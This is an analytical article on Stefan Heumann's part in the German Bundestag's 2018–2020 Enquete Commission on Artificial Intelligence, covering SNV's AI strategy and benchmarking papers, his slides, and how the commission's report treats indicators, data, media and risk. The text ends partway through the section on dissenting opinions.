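# Stefan Heumann on the Bundestag's Enquete Commission on Artificial Intelligence

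## What was the commission, and what was Heumann's place in it?

The Study Commission on Artificial Intelligence (Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz) was a temporary body of the German parliament, the Bundestag. Between September 2018 and October 2020, its 19 members of parliament and 19 outside experts examined how AI was likely to affect business, government, health care, work, transport and the media, and wrote recommendations for lawmakers. Stefan Heumann, then on the management board of the Berlin think tank Stiftung Neue Verantwortung (SNV), was one of the experts. He sat for the Greens, who were in opposition at the time.

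### What an Enquete commission can and cannot do

An Enquete commission produces a report, in which it can recommend new laws or spending. It can invite specialists and divide its work among smaller groups, but it cannot pass laws, and ministers do not have to follow its advice. A recommendation takes effect only if the government acts on it, or if the Bundestag turns it into a bill or a budget line and votes for it.

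The two governing groups, the Christian Democrats (CDU/CSU) and the Social Democrats (SPD), wrote in their plan of May 2018 that politicians and experts were to work out concrete proposals for political decision-makers. The CSU-Landesgruppe (2018), the Bavarian party's members of the Bundestag, published the plan. The official English summary of the final report, from the Bundestag (2020), describes the brief similarly and adds that the members were to develop the recommendations jointly. Anyone looking for one person's ideas in the result therefore starts from a text that 38 people negotiated.

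Several speakers in the founding debate, recorded in the Bundestag's *Plenarprotokoll 19/42* (2018), doubted that the commission's advice would have much effect. Petra Sitte of the left-wing party Die Linke hoped the results would not be filed away and forgotten. Mario Mieruch, who belonged to no parliamentary group, said that five years after the earlier Enquete commission on the internet and digital society had ended, its experts were still complaining that almost none of their proposals had led to political decisions. A heckler from the far-right AfD called the whole thing occupational therapy. But Daniela Kolbe of the SPD liked such commissions because they rest on science and look for agreement across party lines, which she often missed in everyday politics.

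Timing was also a problem. Anna Christmann, who spoke for the Greens, warned the government not to use the commission as an excuse to put off what it had already promised, such as a joint AI centre with France, for which she had seen no concept or budget. Tankred Schipanski of the CDU/CSU replied that this work would go on in parallel, and that the commission could draw on the national AI strategy the government would present that autumn. The government adopted the strategy in November 2018, less than two months after the commission first met, so a report due in 2020 could influence an update of the strategy but hardly the original.

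### From the motion to the report

Four parliamentary groups tabled the motion: CDU/CSU, SPD, the liberal FDP and Die Linke. A press release of the same day, the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist was wir daraus machen* (2018), called the outcome a joint decision of those four, which could leave the impression that the Greens stayed out. They did not. Christmann announced their support in her speech, and when the vote came on 28 June 2018 the presiding officer noted all parliamentary groups in favour. Das Parlament's *Wenn Maschinen denken*, an article in the Bundestag's own weekly, likewise reported that the Greens and the AfD had voted yes. (The official English summary gives 26 June as the founding date, but the plenary record settles the matter.)

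The Greens could also claim some credit for the wording. The commission's title in the May 2018 plan referred to social responsibility and economic potential. By the end of June it referred to "economic, social and ecological potential". Christmann credited good talks between the groups for the broader mandate, and her colleague Dieter Janecek thanked the other groups for taking up green ideas.

The commission first met on 27 September 2018, with Bundestag president Wolfgang Schäuble in attendance (SPD-Bundestagsfraktion, *Bundestag setzt Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz ein*, 2018). Aljoscha Burchardt, an expert who sat for the FDP, explained soon afterwards how it worked, in a conversation printed in FIfF-Kommunikation (2019). A small panel with one lead member from each party first settled the rough direction, and then the whole commission met. The working groups were to be decided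 at a retreat in mid-October.

This led to six project groups, each responsible for its own part of the report. The commission published short versions of three groups' interim findings on 19 December 2019, and the Bundestag debated them the next day. Bitkom (2019), the digital industry's trade association, urged politicians to start on the proposals at once rather than wait until every good idea had been written down.

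When the pandemic began, the groups moved to video conferences and the full commission met online or in hybrid form. A trip to Russia and Finland and some planned focus groups did not take place. The media group's summary of its findings, the Bundestag's *Projektgruppe „KI und Medien“* (2020), is dated 7 September 2020. Three weeks later the commission presented its results in a livestream, and on 28 October it handed over the report, which Bitkom (2020) called a mammoth work. Two members, the trade unionist Lothar Schröder and the SPD politician René Röspel, compiled a reader from the report's roughly 800 pages. They counted 94 meetings of the commission and its project groups, and 71 dissenting opinions (Schröder and Röspel, 2020).

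### How the experts got their seats

Each parliamentary group brought its own experts to the commission. The experts did not apply for their places or sit as a neutral panel of scientists. The SPD introduced its experts to the press on 11 September 2018, two weeks before the first meeting, in the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's release *SPD stellt Sachverständige für Enquete Kommission "Künstliche Intelligenz" vor* (2018). The Bundestag's list of project group members, *Besetzung der Projektgruppen der Enquete-Kommission Künstliche Intelligenz* (2020), also lists every expert in the row of a parliamentary group. A count of the names gives seven experts for the CDU/CSU, four for the SPD, and two each for the AfD, the FDP, Die Linke and the Greens.

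Some experts openly saw their job as representation. Schröder, one of the SPD's four, had been on the national board of the service workers' union ver.di until September 2019 and describes himself as the unions' representative on the commission. At the end he marked 21 union demands in traffic-light colours to show how far he thought the commission had adopted them. Fifteen were green, four yellow and two red. The exercise is useful to a union, but it measures only agreement between two texts. He marked green the demand that AI must meet ethical, democratic and social standards, for example, but everyone on the commission may have agreed with that already. Agreement between the commission's text and the positions of Heumann or SNV likewise does not show that they persuaded anyone.

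### Heumann's two seats

Heumann's name stands in the Greens' row of the official list, next to those of four Green members of parliament and the group's other expert, Hannah Bast. This is good evidence that the Greens chose him. It is no evidence that he belonged to the party or spoke for it. The list gives the position on 12 June 2020:

| Project group | Chair | Greens' full member | Greens' deputy |
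|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Business | Ronja Kemmer (CDU/CSU) | Danyal Bayaz | Dieter Janecek |
| 2. The state | Anke Domscheit-Berg (Die Linke) | Tabea Rößner | Stefan Heumann |
| 3. Health | Anna Christmann (Greens) | Anna Christmann | Hannah Bast |
| 4. Work, education, research | René Röspel (SPD) | Anna Christmann | Danyal Bayaz |
| 5. Mobility | Daniela Kluckert (FDP) | Dieter Janecek | Hannah Bast |
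| 6. Media | Joana Cotar (AfD) | Tabea Rößner | Stefan Heumann |

Heumann was Rößner's deputy in two groups, one with a chair from Die Linke and the other with a chair from the AfD. The group on the state worked in three teams, which covered public administration, smart cities and open data, and security. The media group dealt with deep fakes, recommendation systems, social bots, political microtargeting and the regulation of large platforms, among other things.

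Heumann was a deputy only in the project groups; in the commission itself he was one of the 19 experts like any other. The Greens had one full seat out of 13 in each of his two groups, and they gave the full seat to a member of parliament in all six groups, so his being a deputy does not seem to reflect a judgment of him. Die Linke did the same. The FDP did the opposite in four groups, with an expert in the full seat and a politician as deputy. The list includes no note on what a deputy was allowed to do. Heumann may have attended every meeting of both groups or stood in only when Rößner was away, and he may or may not have had a vote. His name on the list is therefore weak evidence that he wrote any particular passage of the two groups' reports.

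Heumann's standing came from his job. *Stefan Heumann*, a profile by the American-German Institute in Washington, describes him as co-director of SNV, a nonprofit think tank in Berlin that works on technology and public policy. He had a doctorate, had written for German and international media, and advised acatech, the German academy of science and engineering, on technology assessment. He signed *Nationale KI-Strategien in EU und USA*, a set of slides for the commission, as a member of SNV's management board and used its letterhead. SNV, which has since renamed itself interface, now hosts the slides on its website. It was publishing its own papers on AI policy in these years, so Heumann came to the commission with positions already in print.

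### Closed doors, leaks and "political games"

Before the commission existed, the members argued about how it should work. The Greens had proposed an amendment to make all its meetings public. Christmann thought it wrong for a commission on a technology that needs public trust to meet in private. Janecek cited the example of France, where the mathematician and politician Cédric Villani had taken the subject to more than 200 local events on President Macron's behalf. Die Linke, the AfD and one FDP member voted with the Greens, but the amendment failed, which Das Parlament attributes to the votes of the CDU/CSU and the SPD.

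The commission later made some concessions to its critics. It put the experts' presentations online and published summaries of the project groups' findings. According to Liquid Democracy's *Enquete Commission AI*, it also ran a website for public comments from January to July 2020, and the organisers were to turn the comments into an expert opinion for the members. But the discussions could still be closed. The retreat of 29 and 30 November 2019, for example, was not public, according to its agenda (Bundestag, 2019). An outsider could read an expert's slides from such a session without knowing how the others had received them.

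Within three weeks of that retreat, the SPD was complaining about leaks, which closed meetings make possible. In the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's statement on the interim findings, *Der Mehrwert von KI muss sozial sein* (2019), Röspel said that the subject was too important for political games and indiscretions, and that things had to change in the coming year. He named no member, parliamentary group or leaked document, so any link between his complaint and Heumann, or any other critic of the closed meetings, would be a guess.

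In his statement, Röspel also complained that not all members had always understood the commission's task, which he wrote was to show that AI can offer more opportunities than risks. This was narrower than the task he had described at the first meeting, when he promised a balanced debate that would name the potential of AI as well as its risks. A member who dwelt on the risks could fairly have answered that the original brief covered them. By the day of the handover Röspel had softened. The 38 members had debated, analysed and sometimes quarrelled, according to the SPD-Bundestagsfraktion's *Künstliche Intelligenz ist die nächste Stufe der Digitalisierung* (2020).

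## What did Heumann and SNV want from German AI policy?

Heumann and three others wrote SNV's outline for a national AI strategy, published in German in May 2018 and in English in July. He then led work on a paper about how to tell whether such a strategy is working. He and his co-authors wanted the government to strengthen everything that AI development depends on, rather than a few research programmes, and to commit to goals that outsiders could check.

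### An AI ecosystem

Harhoff, Heumann and colleagues (2018) argued in *Outline for a German Strategy for Artificial Intelligence* that nobody can predict how AI research will develop over the next five to ten years, so a government should not bet on particular methods. Their example was deep learning, in which large neural networks learn from huge amounts of data. Few people foresaw its success, because it depended on data and graphics processors that became available only later. A strategy should therefore let different approaches compete and strengthen the links between researchers, companies, investors and the wider public, a network they called an AI ecosystem. They thought this ecosystem was also the best answer to the loss of researchers to American technology companies, which offered similar academic freedom and often much better pay, and that more research money alone would not bring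 those researchers back.

Heumann and SNV wanted more money for AI research. They estimated that the federal government was spending about €27 million a year on it, enough for some 335 researchers. The Vector Institute, a single research centre in Toronto, had received about €131 million from public and private sources. The English version of their paper says it is "safe to say" that Germany spent less than Britain or France. The German version, *Eckpunkte einer nationalen Strategie für Künstliche Intelligenz* (2018), more cautiously calls this a reasonable presumption and acknowledges that it has no comparable foreign figures.

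Research was the first of seven fields of action. The second was skills, where the proposals aimed to spread AI knowledge widely by teaching engineers and natural scientists the basics and having universities of applied sciences advise medium-sized firms in their regions.

They covered the third field, data, in the most detail. They wrote that Europe could not beat American and Chinese platforms at collecting the largest datasets, so it should concentrate on machine data from industry, data quality and methods that need little data. Companies could share data in pools that only contributors may search, a rule credit bureaus have used for decades to prevent free riding. Large companies might pay more for access, and a company that used the data for purposes it had not recorded in advance could lose access. They also recognized that rivals might use a pool to coordinate prices, or that a dominant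 company might gain the most from it.

The other four fields were computing hardware, business, society and international cooperation. On hardware, the paper cited the American export ban that had cut the Chinese company ZTE off from important components in April 2018 as a warning to Europe, which also relied on American chips. For small and medium-sized companies, it proposed state-funded laboratories where they could try out AI cheaply, and it called for more venture capital from public funds. It also wanted citizens to be able to experiment with the technology. It recommended that Germany start its international cooperation with France, because agreement across the whole EU would take longer.

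In the German summary, the authors also complained that the national debate centred on regulatory and ethical questions and research funding, and left out the ecosystem. As signs that ethics was already on the agenda, they listed a Bertelsmann Foundation project, the new watchdog organisation AlgorithmWatch, a conference in Berlin and the planned commission itself. These examples support the claim that ethics was getting attention, but hardly show that it was crowding out economic policy. The English summary omits the complaint, perhaps because the government had published a first set of key points for its strategy by July, though the authors gave no reason for the change.

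Both versions include the milder claim that ethics and regulation will not be enough to compete internationally. Harhoff and his co-authors did not want less of either. They called the ethical discussion undoubtedly important and wrote that AI has to comply with existing law and values, but they left the details to others and focused on research, economic and education policy. The seven people they thanked for advice in the German version fit that focus, since they were founders, investors and scientists, and none came from a civil society group.

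### Measurable goals

The outline already included a demand for "concrete, relevant and measurable benchmarks". Heumann returned to this demand in *Erfolgsmessung von KI-Strategien* (2018), written with Nicolas Zahn, a political scientist who had worked at SNV that July on a fellowship. SNV published the paper on 26 September, the day before the commission's first meeting. Heumann and Zahn wrote that the government's key points had taken up SNV's demand for a strong AI ecosystem, but here too the agreement between the texts does not prove that SNV influenced the government.

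Heumann and Zahn thought the key points lacked any measurable goal. They saw this as an old weakness of German digital policy, since earlier strategies such as the Digital Agenda had been too vague for the government to turn quickly into concrete measures. In the English version of November, *Benchmarking National AI Strategies* (Heumann and Zahn, 2018), they added that citizens and politicians were left wondering what the government was trying to achieve, by when, and whether it was making progress. By then the government had adopted the full strategy. They reported that it had also been criticised for lacking measurable objectives, but they named no critic and did not analyse its text.

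Their remedy starts with two distinctions. An input indicator describes what a government puts into a goal, and an output indicator describes whether the goal is getting closer. Either kind can be a number or a quality. The authors gave one example of each:

| | Input indicator | Output indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Quantitative | Size of the research budget | Count of patents on AI |
| Qualitative | More agile rules for research grants | Standards for the quality of AI |

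"Agile" here means that the rules cut bureaucracy and increase competition for the money. An output indicator does not need a matching input. For example, the number of new start-ups is worth knowing even if no programme supports them.

Heumann and Zahn then looked for such indicators in the plans of five countries and the EU:

| | Input | Output |
|---|---|---|
| China (2017) | Many measures, but no planned spending | World's leading place for AI by 2030, with an AI industry worth about €1.3 trillion |
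| US (2016) | A research plan, but no national strategy | Benchmarks for the performance of AI systems, none for the plan itself |
| UK (2018) | Budgets for the proposed policies | 2,000 government-funded doctoral students by 2025, over 2,000 experts on special visas, over €7.8 billion in extra venture capital within a decade |
| France (2018) | €1.5 billion for research over four years, which President Macron announced separately | None |
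| Finland (2017) | €100 million more for innovation | 4% of GDP for innovation in the long term, and a reference to the need for indicators |
| EU (2018) | Public and private investment to rise from €4–5 billion to €20 billion | None |

The authors concluded that only China and the UK had set themselves numerical output targets, and that no country had systematically derived indicators from its goals. They saw two reasons for this. First, most governments had defined AI very broadly or not at all, and without a clear definition a government cannot say how many more AI researchers it wants. Second, strategies were also communication tools. Working on one made ministries think about the technology, and questions of measurement seemed too specialised for that purpose.

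Heumann and Zahn's sorting is less clean than they made it look. The British government could reach 2,000 funded doctoral students by paying for them, so that target measures inputs at least as much as results. Finland's 4% of GDP is also spending. Heumann and Zahn described China's €1.3 trillion as a contribution to GDP in their text, but as the worth of Chinese AI companies in their chart caption, which is a different quantity. The plans still support their main finding, that governments wrote far more about what they would do than about how anyone would know it had worked.

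### What was wrong with the existing rankings

Heumann and Zahn advised governments against simply using one of the published AI rankings. They examined eleven indices and trend reports, most of them by consultancies, and distinguished four ways of building an index.

Surveys can pick up new trends, but the answers depend on who is asked and what each respondent takes AI to be. A second method, combining existing indices, takes little work but carries over all their faults. The consultancy Oxford Insights used it to rank governments by their readiness for AI. It placed Estonia, which the authors called the world leader in digital government, 23rd, behind Mexico and Poland, and did not explain how it had weighted its sources.

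Data-driven indices start from whatever data is available. The investment firm Asgard and the consultancy Roland Berger compared countries by their number of AI start-ups because Asgard already had a list of them. DeepMind, which Google had bought for around €580 million, counted as much as a Berlin start-up with fewer than ten employees.

The fourth method works in the opposite direction. An index's makers first define a strong AI ecosystem, then derive indicators from that definition, and only then look for data. Heumann and Zahn clearly preferred this method in principle, but found no index that used it. It is expensive, and even a perfect indicator is useless if nobody can collect the data for it. They therefore settled for using existing data and surveys where necessary and discussing the flaws openly. They singled out the AI Index, a project led by researchers from Stanford and MIT,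 as one of the few that were already this open.

### A definition, indicators and a watch on trends

Heumann and Zahn proposed a three-part cycle. The government would first settle which research fields and applications count as AI, then choose input and output indicators for each part of the ecosystem. Meanwhile, a monitoring team would follow developments in the technology so that the definition and indicators could change with it. They suggested indicators for seven areas that match the outline's fields, including the number of doctorates, the market shares of hardware suppliers, and the Foreign Office's work on international standards.

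They divided the work between politics and science. Decisions about money and laws belong to the government and parliament. An independent research institute, free from political influence, would develop the output indicators, collect the data and publish regular reports. The authors admitted that this carried some political risk, since the government would be paying for an evaluation of its own work. They called the cost relatively modest but gave no estimate. (Whether Germany adopted anything of the kind is a matter for a later section.)

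Heumann and Zahn used AI professorships to show why a definition has to come first. A government that wants more of them must decide what counts as one. A professor of machine learning obviously qualifies, but it is harder to say whether a statistician does, or a biologist who uses neural networks, or a lawyer who works on automated decisions.

The paper did not take the example further, but the rest of its scheme fits it well. The quantitative input would be the money for new chairs, and a qualitative one might be a faster appointment procedure. The obvious output is the number of chairs that universities have filled, not just advertised. That number is a weak measure of research or teaching, so the institute would also count doctorates, papers at leading conferences and professors who came from top universities abroad.

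It could still go wrong. Suppose a country has 100 AI chairs and wants 150. Universities could get more than halfway there by renaming 30 existing computer science chairs, without hiring anyone. They could recruit from each other, which adds no one until someone fills the vacant posts. They could appoint weaker candidates to meet a deadline. The count would also jump if the monitoring team added a new field to its definition of AI, and the institute would then have to publish the old and new series side by side to show what had really changed.

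### Do measurable targets distort policy?

Heumann and Zahn acknowledged that numbers can mislead. They wrote that meeting a benchmark should never be an end in itself, and that one must keep asking whether an indicator measures what it is supposed to measure. Some questions may have no usable indicator. They also warned that their study was not comprehensive. But they did not think these limits justified avoiding measurement, because in their view the benefits clearly outweighed the problems.

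This deals with bad data better than with changed behaviour. A common objection to targets, often called Goodhart's law, is that people work towards the number and neglect what it stands for. The count of renamed chairs in the example could be accurate. An independent institute would keep ministers from tampering with the figures, but it would not control the universities that produce them. Using many indicators helps more, because it is harder to improve the figures for doctorates, conference papers and foreign appointments all at once by relabelling. The paper does not make that argument or discuss how universities, companies or ministries might adapt to the targets.

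Heumann and Zahn also wanted two things from output indicators that are hard to reconcile. In one passage the indicators are the strategy's clearly defined objectives, but in another they only provide hints, which nobody should blindly trust or act upon. The objection is a good reason to use few indicators as targets, but a weak reason to reject the monitoring they proposed. A government could publish a wide set of figures every year, attach no targets or money to most of them, and still learn a good deal about whether its policy was working.

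### The indicators of March 2019

SNV's next step was to draw up an actual list. Its partner was appliedAI, an initiative of the Munich start-up centre UnternehmerTUM, which announced the result in *KPIs for AI-Strategies* (2019) on 9 March. Heumann and Andreas Liebl of appliedAI were the contacts. The two organisations first collected possible indicators, then invited experts to a workshop to rate them from 1 to 10, once for relevance and once for ease of collection. The participants included people from Google, BMW, Siemens and the insurer Munich Re, as well as Harhoff. Four of the ratings in appliedAI's *Mit Indikatoren zum Erfolg!*, the slides with the full set, give a good idea of the problem:

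| Indicator | Relevance | Ease | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public money for AI research | 2 | 7 | The amount does not show how sensibly anyone spends it |
| Patent applications by German companies | 3 | 9 | Most uses of AI may never lead to a patent application |
| AI graduates per year | 7 | 7 | Someone must define an AI graduate |
| Share of products and uses that involve AI | 9 | 2 | It takes surveys of companies |

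Six months earlier, Heumann and Zahn had used research money and patents as their examples of quantitative indicators. The experts thought both were easy to collect but not very informative. SNV and appliedAI found only one indicator that was both relevant and easy to collect, the number of graduates, although papers at top conferences came close with a six on each scale. They warned against measuring only what is easy and then acting on it, which answers the worry about distorted policy better than anything in the 2018 paper. For many of the indicators, they also noted how the figure could be misread. High corporate research spending, for instance, could even indicate that companies were putting little AI into practice.

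The slides do not include a count of professorships. The closest indicator, which the experts did not rate, is the number of top international researchers who take up posts in Germany. SNV and appliedAI suggested identifying top researchers by their h-index, a score based on how often other researchers cite someone's publications. But the experts had given the h-index a 1 for relevance, so even an indicator that considers the quality of researchers rather than the number of chairs would depend on a score they did not trust.

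The list covers government and civil society least thoroughly. SNV and appliedAI added the indicators for expertise in the ministries, regulation and the role of civil society groups only after the workshop. One reason may be that all the participants they named came from companies or research.

SNV worked on these subjects elsewhere. In May 2018 it published a paper by Jörg Drechsler and Nicola Jentzsch on synthetic data, artificial records that can replace personal ones and that statistics authorities had used for years. *Towards Civil Strategization of AI in Germany* (Jones 2022) names SNV among the think tanks that dealt with AI in government, data protection, technical standards and ethics guidelines. Jones also quotes a 2020 paper by Beining and colleagues at SNV, who found that European civil society organisations working on AI "are not sufficiently consulted" and struggle to influence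 policy. They called for a European "AI and society" ecosystem, which extends the 2018 idea to the groups that had played only a small part in it. Jones's figures for the German strategy support their complaint. Independent civil society groups made up less than a tenth of the 91 participants in the government's 2018 online consultation, and only one such group was among the 142 participants in the expert meetings that September.

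## What can be shown of Heumann's part in the commission's work and report?

Heumann's slides, *Nationale KI-Strategien in EU und USA*, are the clearest evidence of what he told the commission. In them he listed seven topics that he thought other countries' strategies had neglected. The commission's report covers all seven. But the report is a joint text, and the recommendation closest to Heumann's published position comes from a project group he did not sit on.

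### The slides

The slides carry a committee stamp but no date or session number. Their content suggests that they date from the first months of the commission's work. Heumann wrote that the US still had no national AI strategy and that the Trump administration had held only one meeting of experts at the White House. President Trump signed an executive order on AI in February 2019, so the slides are probably older than that. Heumann also ended with questions about how the commission should position itself, which would fit a commission that had just started.

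Heumann attributed American strength in AI to Google, Amazon and Facebook, which each combined huge amounts of data, technical knowledge, uses for AI and money to invest. The US also led the world in AI publications, and Silicon Valley attracted the best experts from around the world. Hardly any of this came from a government plan. The Obama administration had started a debate with reports on research, automation and jobs. Under Trump, according to Heumann, mostly the military and the security agencies worked on AI, while economic policy left Silicon Valley largely alone. He considered it very uncertain how stricter immigration rules would affect the supply of skilled people.

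The leading country had got ahead without a national strategy, which is slightly awkward for a talk about such strategies. The slides do not address this, but the outline Heumann had written with Harhoff and others suggests an answer, which is that a country without a Silicon Valley has to build its AI ecosystem deliberately.

Heumann sorted the European countries into three groups. The pioneers were Britain, France, Sweden, Finland and Estonia, where the government usually drove the strategy. Norway, Switzerland, Italy, Denmark and Belgium had made AI part of their general digital strategies. (Norway and Switzerland are not in the EU, although the title refers to it.) Spain, Poland, Austria, Ireland and three others had first initiatives but no plan that covered all ministries.

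He then looked more closely at three of the pioneers. He chose France because of the Franco-German partnership and because its process had been so visible. Cédric Villani's team had talked to 400 experts around the world, analysed the policies of 15 countries and consulted citizens through events, a survey and an online platform. He chose Finland for its practical approach, which combined an analysis of strengths and weaknesses with concrete recommendations.

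Heumann was interested in Britain partly because its parliament had played a prominent role, which made it the closest thing to a model for the Enquete commission. A House of Lords committee had published a report on AI in 2018. He highlighted the committee's ethical principles, its emphasis on data protection and on educating citizens, and its demand that autonomous systems never have the power to decide whether to injure or kill people.

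Heumann found that most strategies covered research funding, economic potential, the transfer of research to companies, work, education, ethics and regulation, and that most claimed international leadership. He thought seven other topics received too little attention: what AI means, data, the effects on democracy and the digital public sphere, security policy, the problems of particular sectors, a country's strengths and weaknesses as a location for AI, and indicators of success.

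Heumann's slides contain exceptions to his list. France treated data as the precondition for everything else, and Britain had a survey of its AI scene covering 1,000 companies and 600 investors. The list therefore describes a tendency, and the slides do not show how he arrived at it. The claim about indicators is the best supported, because he and Zahn had searched the plans of five countries and the EU for them.

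At the end he urged the commission to see its work in an international context and asked four questions:

- Should it follow the existing strategies or try to stand out with new perspectives?
- How should it deal with the fact that governments were leading on strategy?
- How should it balance public debate against work on the substance?
- How did the German strategy and the commission relate to what other countries and the EU were doing?

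The question about governments was uncomfortable because Heumann's own comparison suggested that countries did not usually make their AI strategies in parliamentary commissions.

### The neglected topics in the final report

The commission dealt with Heumann's seven topics as follows, according to the Bundestag's English summary of the final report and the media group's own summary:

| Topic on the slides | In the commission's work |
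|---|---|
| What AI means | A chapter that clarifies the term but does not formally define it |
| Data | Trust centres for sharing data, common standards, more open data |
| Democracy and the public sphere | A project group on media, limits on political microtargeting |
| Security policy | A team on security in the group on the state, a ban on lethal autonomous weapons |
| Particular sectors | Project groups on fields such as health and mobility, rules for each sector |
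| Strengths and weaknesses | Analyses for business, health and the media |
| Indicators of success | A "dynamic goal and monitoring system" |

The overlap is weak evidence of Heumann's influence. A report of some 800 pages on AI and society could hardly have left out data or security, and the analysis of strengths and weaknesses that he liked in the Finnish strategy is a standard tool of management consultants. Definition and measurement are a better test, because his views on both were specific and less common.

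Heumann and Zahn wanted a definition first, but the commission deliberately did not define AI, after its members repeatedly complained that the term was awkward and emotionally charged. In the extracts that Schröder and Röspel compiled, the general report describes AI systems as intelligent systems that people design to solve complex problems, and then uses the term only for systems that learn. That description is good enough for debating benefits and risks, but not for counting AI professors, since it leaves open whether to include a biologist who uses neural networks.

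The commission also decided to concentrate on "weak" AI, meaning systems for particular tasks, and only on those already in use or realistic within the next few years. The general report gives three reasons: no existing system came anywhere near human abilities, researchers disagreed about how near one could ever come, and the commission thought it very unlikely that one would match them in the short or medium term. Six years later that judgement looks too confident, because a single language model can now write software and prove mathematical theorems.

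Harhoff, Heumann and their co-authors had been more careful in 2018, when they called the course of AI research unpredictable. If it was, the commission could still have started with the systems it knew, but it had less reason to set the others aside for the whole report. Heumann and Zahn's monitoring team would have been one way to keep the question open. The whole commission was responsible for the general report, which includes the chapter on weak AI, so the chapter is not evidence of what Heumann thought of the decision.

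### Goals and monitoring

The business group came closest to the scheme that Heumann and Zahn had proposed. In the Bundestag's summary of the group's findings, dated 18 December 2019, it recommended an adaptable system of goals and monitoring. It wrote that this would require the government to attach qualitative and quantitative indicators to the goals and measures of its AI strategy to measure progress. Heumann and Zahn had asked for the same in 2018, also distinguishing between qualitative and quantitative indicators.

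But Heumann was not in the business group, where two members of parliament held the Greens' places. The group met from February to September 2019, so its members could have read the list of indicators that SNV and appliedAI published in March. They also had other models, as their summary cites an indicator-based comparison of 12 countries with Germany by the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung, a foundation close to the CDU, and refers to the benchmarking projects of the OECD, the EU and the G20.

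The two proposals also differ. Heumann and Zahn wanted an independent research institute to do the measuring. The business group wanted the monitoring to support a central steering body for AI with the power to issue instructions, and the group's summary does not mention an independent institute. The two ideas could be combined, with the institute producing the figures and the central body acting on them. If the steering body measured its own success, however, it would have an incentive to overstate it.

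The final report kept the monitoring system and the central body. The commission also wanted better data on the economic effects of AI, as a basis for decisions. The official English summary leaves out the sentence about indicators, but it shortens every recommendation it quotes, so the omission may not mean that the commission had changed its mind.

Other parts of the business group's text also resemble SNV's outline. The group wanted ecosystems for start-ups, pools of data and more venture capital. It warned that a pioneer in ethics has little chance without technical ability, solid infrastructure and business models that can grow. The outline had similarly claimed that ethics and regulation would not be enough. In 2018, Heumann and his co-authors had presumed that Germany was spending less than Britain or France, but Germany now planned to spend €3 billion by 2025, which the group thought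 was more than either country. That sum still seemed small compared with the €12.8 billion that the group reported for a single Chinese city.

The group did not agree on everything. A minority thought that only AI that serves the common good deserved public money. The SPD and Green parliamentary groups rejected the view that protecting personal data was an obstacle to AI in Germany and Europe. Heumann may or may not have shared their position on data protection.

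### The two groups in which Heumann was a deputy

The group on the state dealt with security, one of the topics on his list. It wanted the authorities to check whether each use of AI for public safety is proportionate and to weigh it against the fundamental rights of those affected. It also wanted the federal government to keep working for a worldwide ban on lethal autonomous weapons that as many countries as possible could join. The recommendation on weapons fits the House of Lords committee's demand that Heumann had put on his slides. It fits a demand of the union ver.di equally well, and Schröder marked it green in his own comparison. Its wording alone does not show whether Heumann or Schröder, if either, brought it in.

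The group also recommended research on how often officials contradict the software that advises them. Schröder and Röspel's extracts from the general report explain why this matters in law. German authorities may fully automate a decision only where a statute allows it and the outcome follows strictly from fixed conditions. Where an official has discretion, a court must be able to review the reasons for the decision, which rules out a system that cannot reveal them.

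There was no specific rule for software that only advises officials. If officials nearly always follow the advice, the advice itself can put the citizen at a disadvantage, and the authority may need a statute before using the software. The case for a statute is weaker if officials often overrule the advice. Whether parliament had to act therefore depended on how often officials follow the advice, which still needed study.

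The media group, which met from October 2019 to July 2020, covered democracy and the public sphere. According to the Bundestag's summary of its findings, the group worried most that large platforms choose what people see, including political content, to keep them engaged, and that users, researchers and regulators could not understand how. It wanted the platforms to open interfaces giving journalists, researchers and market regulators access to the data. Who should see which data, and how they would have to protect and document it, still had to be worked out.

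The group itself needed such access. Nobody had studied systematically whether social media in Germany and Europe create filter bubbles, in which people see only views like their own. The specialists it asked about social bots gave very different answers. The group reported that a bot was technically very unlikely to be able to influence a political discussion by posting generated text, because debates depend on context and their vocabulary keeps changing. It reported this two years before ChatGPT was released, and today's language models can handle both context and changing vocabulary.

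The group recommended a binding limit on the personal data that advertisers and platforms may use for political microtargeting, though it also called for more research on whether such advertising affects votes. It proposed an independent body to help journalists, the police, companies and political institutions check suspected deep fakes. It wanted publishers to label AI-generated texts consistently. It strongly advised against the routine use of AI upload filters without human control, because they could not reliably recognise copyright breaches when these depended on context or an existing licence.

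Much of this addresses Heumann's complaint that national strategies neglected the subject. But the summary gives only the majority's position and does not identify who wrote any passage. It mentions Heumann only in the list of members. He may have written some of the recommendations on platforms, but it is equally possible that he argued against one of them and lost.

### Risk

The general report's chapter on risk came out of a dispute. The Data Ethics Commission, a separate body that advised the government, had recommended sorting AI systems into general risk classes in advance. The Enquete commission discussed the question at its 18th session on 10 February 2020. The Bundestag's *Tagesordnung* (2020), the agenda, announced a talk by Katharina Zweig, an expert who sat for Die Linke, and set aside about two hours in public. The members did not agree on general risk classes, which the final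 summary calls controversial.

The commission recommended that lawmakers impose requirements only on high-risk uses of AI, rather than treat all AI as suspect. It said the transparency and traceability required of a system should depend on how critical the system is in the particular case. Image recognition software, for example, might face strict requirements in cancer diagnosis and none in sorting parcels. The commission wanted the existing authorities for each sector to do most of the supervision, since they already know the field. It also wanted Germany to press for a uniform EU strategy on risk, with certificates, approval procedures and voluntary commitments.

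This avoids forcing very different products into one scheme. But someone still has to decide which uses are high-risk, and if each sector's authority decides separately, similar systems may face different rules. The proposed uniform European approach would reduce that problem but not remove it.

There is little reason to expect that Heumann influenced this chapter in particular. His slides list ethics and regulation among the topics that national strategies already covered, and in 2018 he and his co-authors left the details of both to others.

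### Dissenting opinions

Dissenting opinions are signed, so they are much better evidence of someone's views than a project group's text. The final report contains 71 dissenting opinions and six replies. The English summary lists the signatories of three of the opinions, two from the CDU/CSU and one from Die Linke, and Heumann is not among them.

The first CDU/CSU dissent concerns data and the general report's recommendations on law. In those recommendations, the majority wanted to preserve the balance between data protection and innovation in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation. It proposed clearing up legal doubts partly through codes of conduct and certificates, reviewing the voluntary commitments after five years and replacing them with legislation if necessary. It also wanted lawmakers to consider making it a crime to deliberately identify people from anonymised data. Eight members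 of parliament and six of the CDU/CSU group's seven experts signed the dissent.

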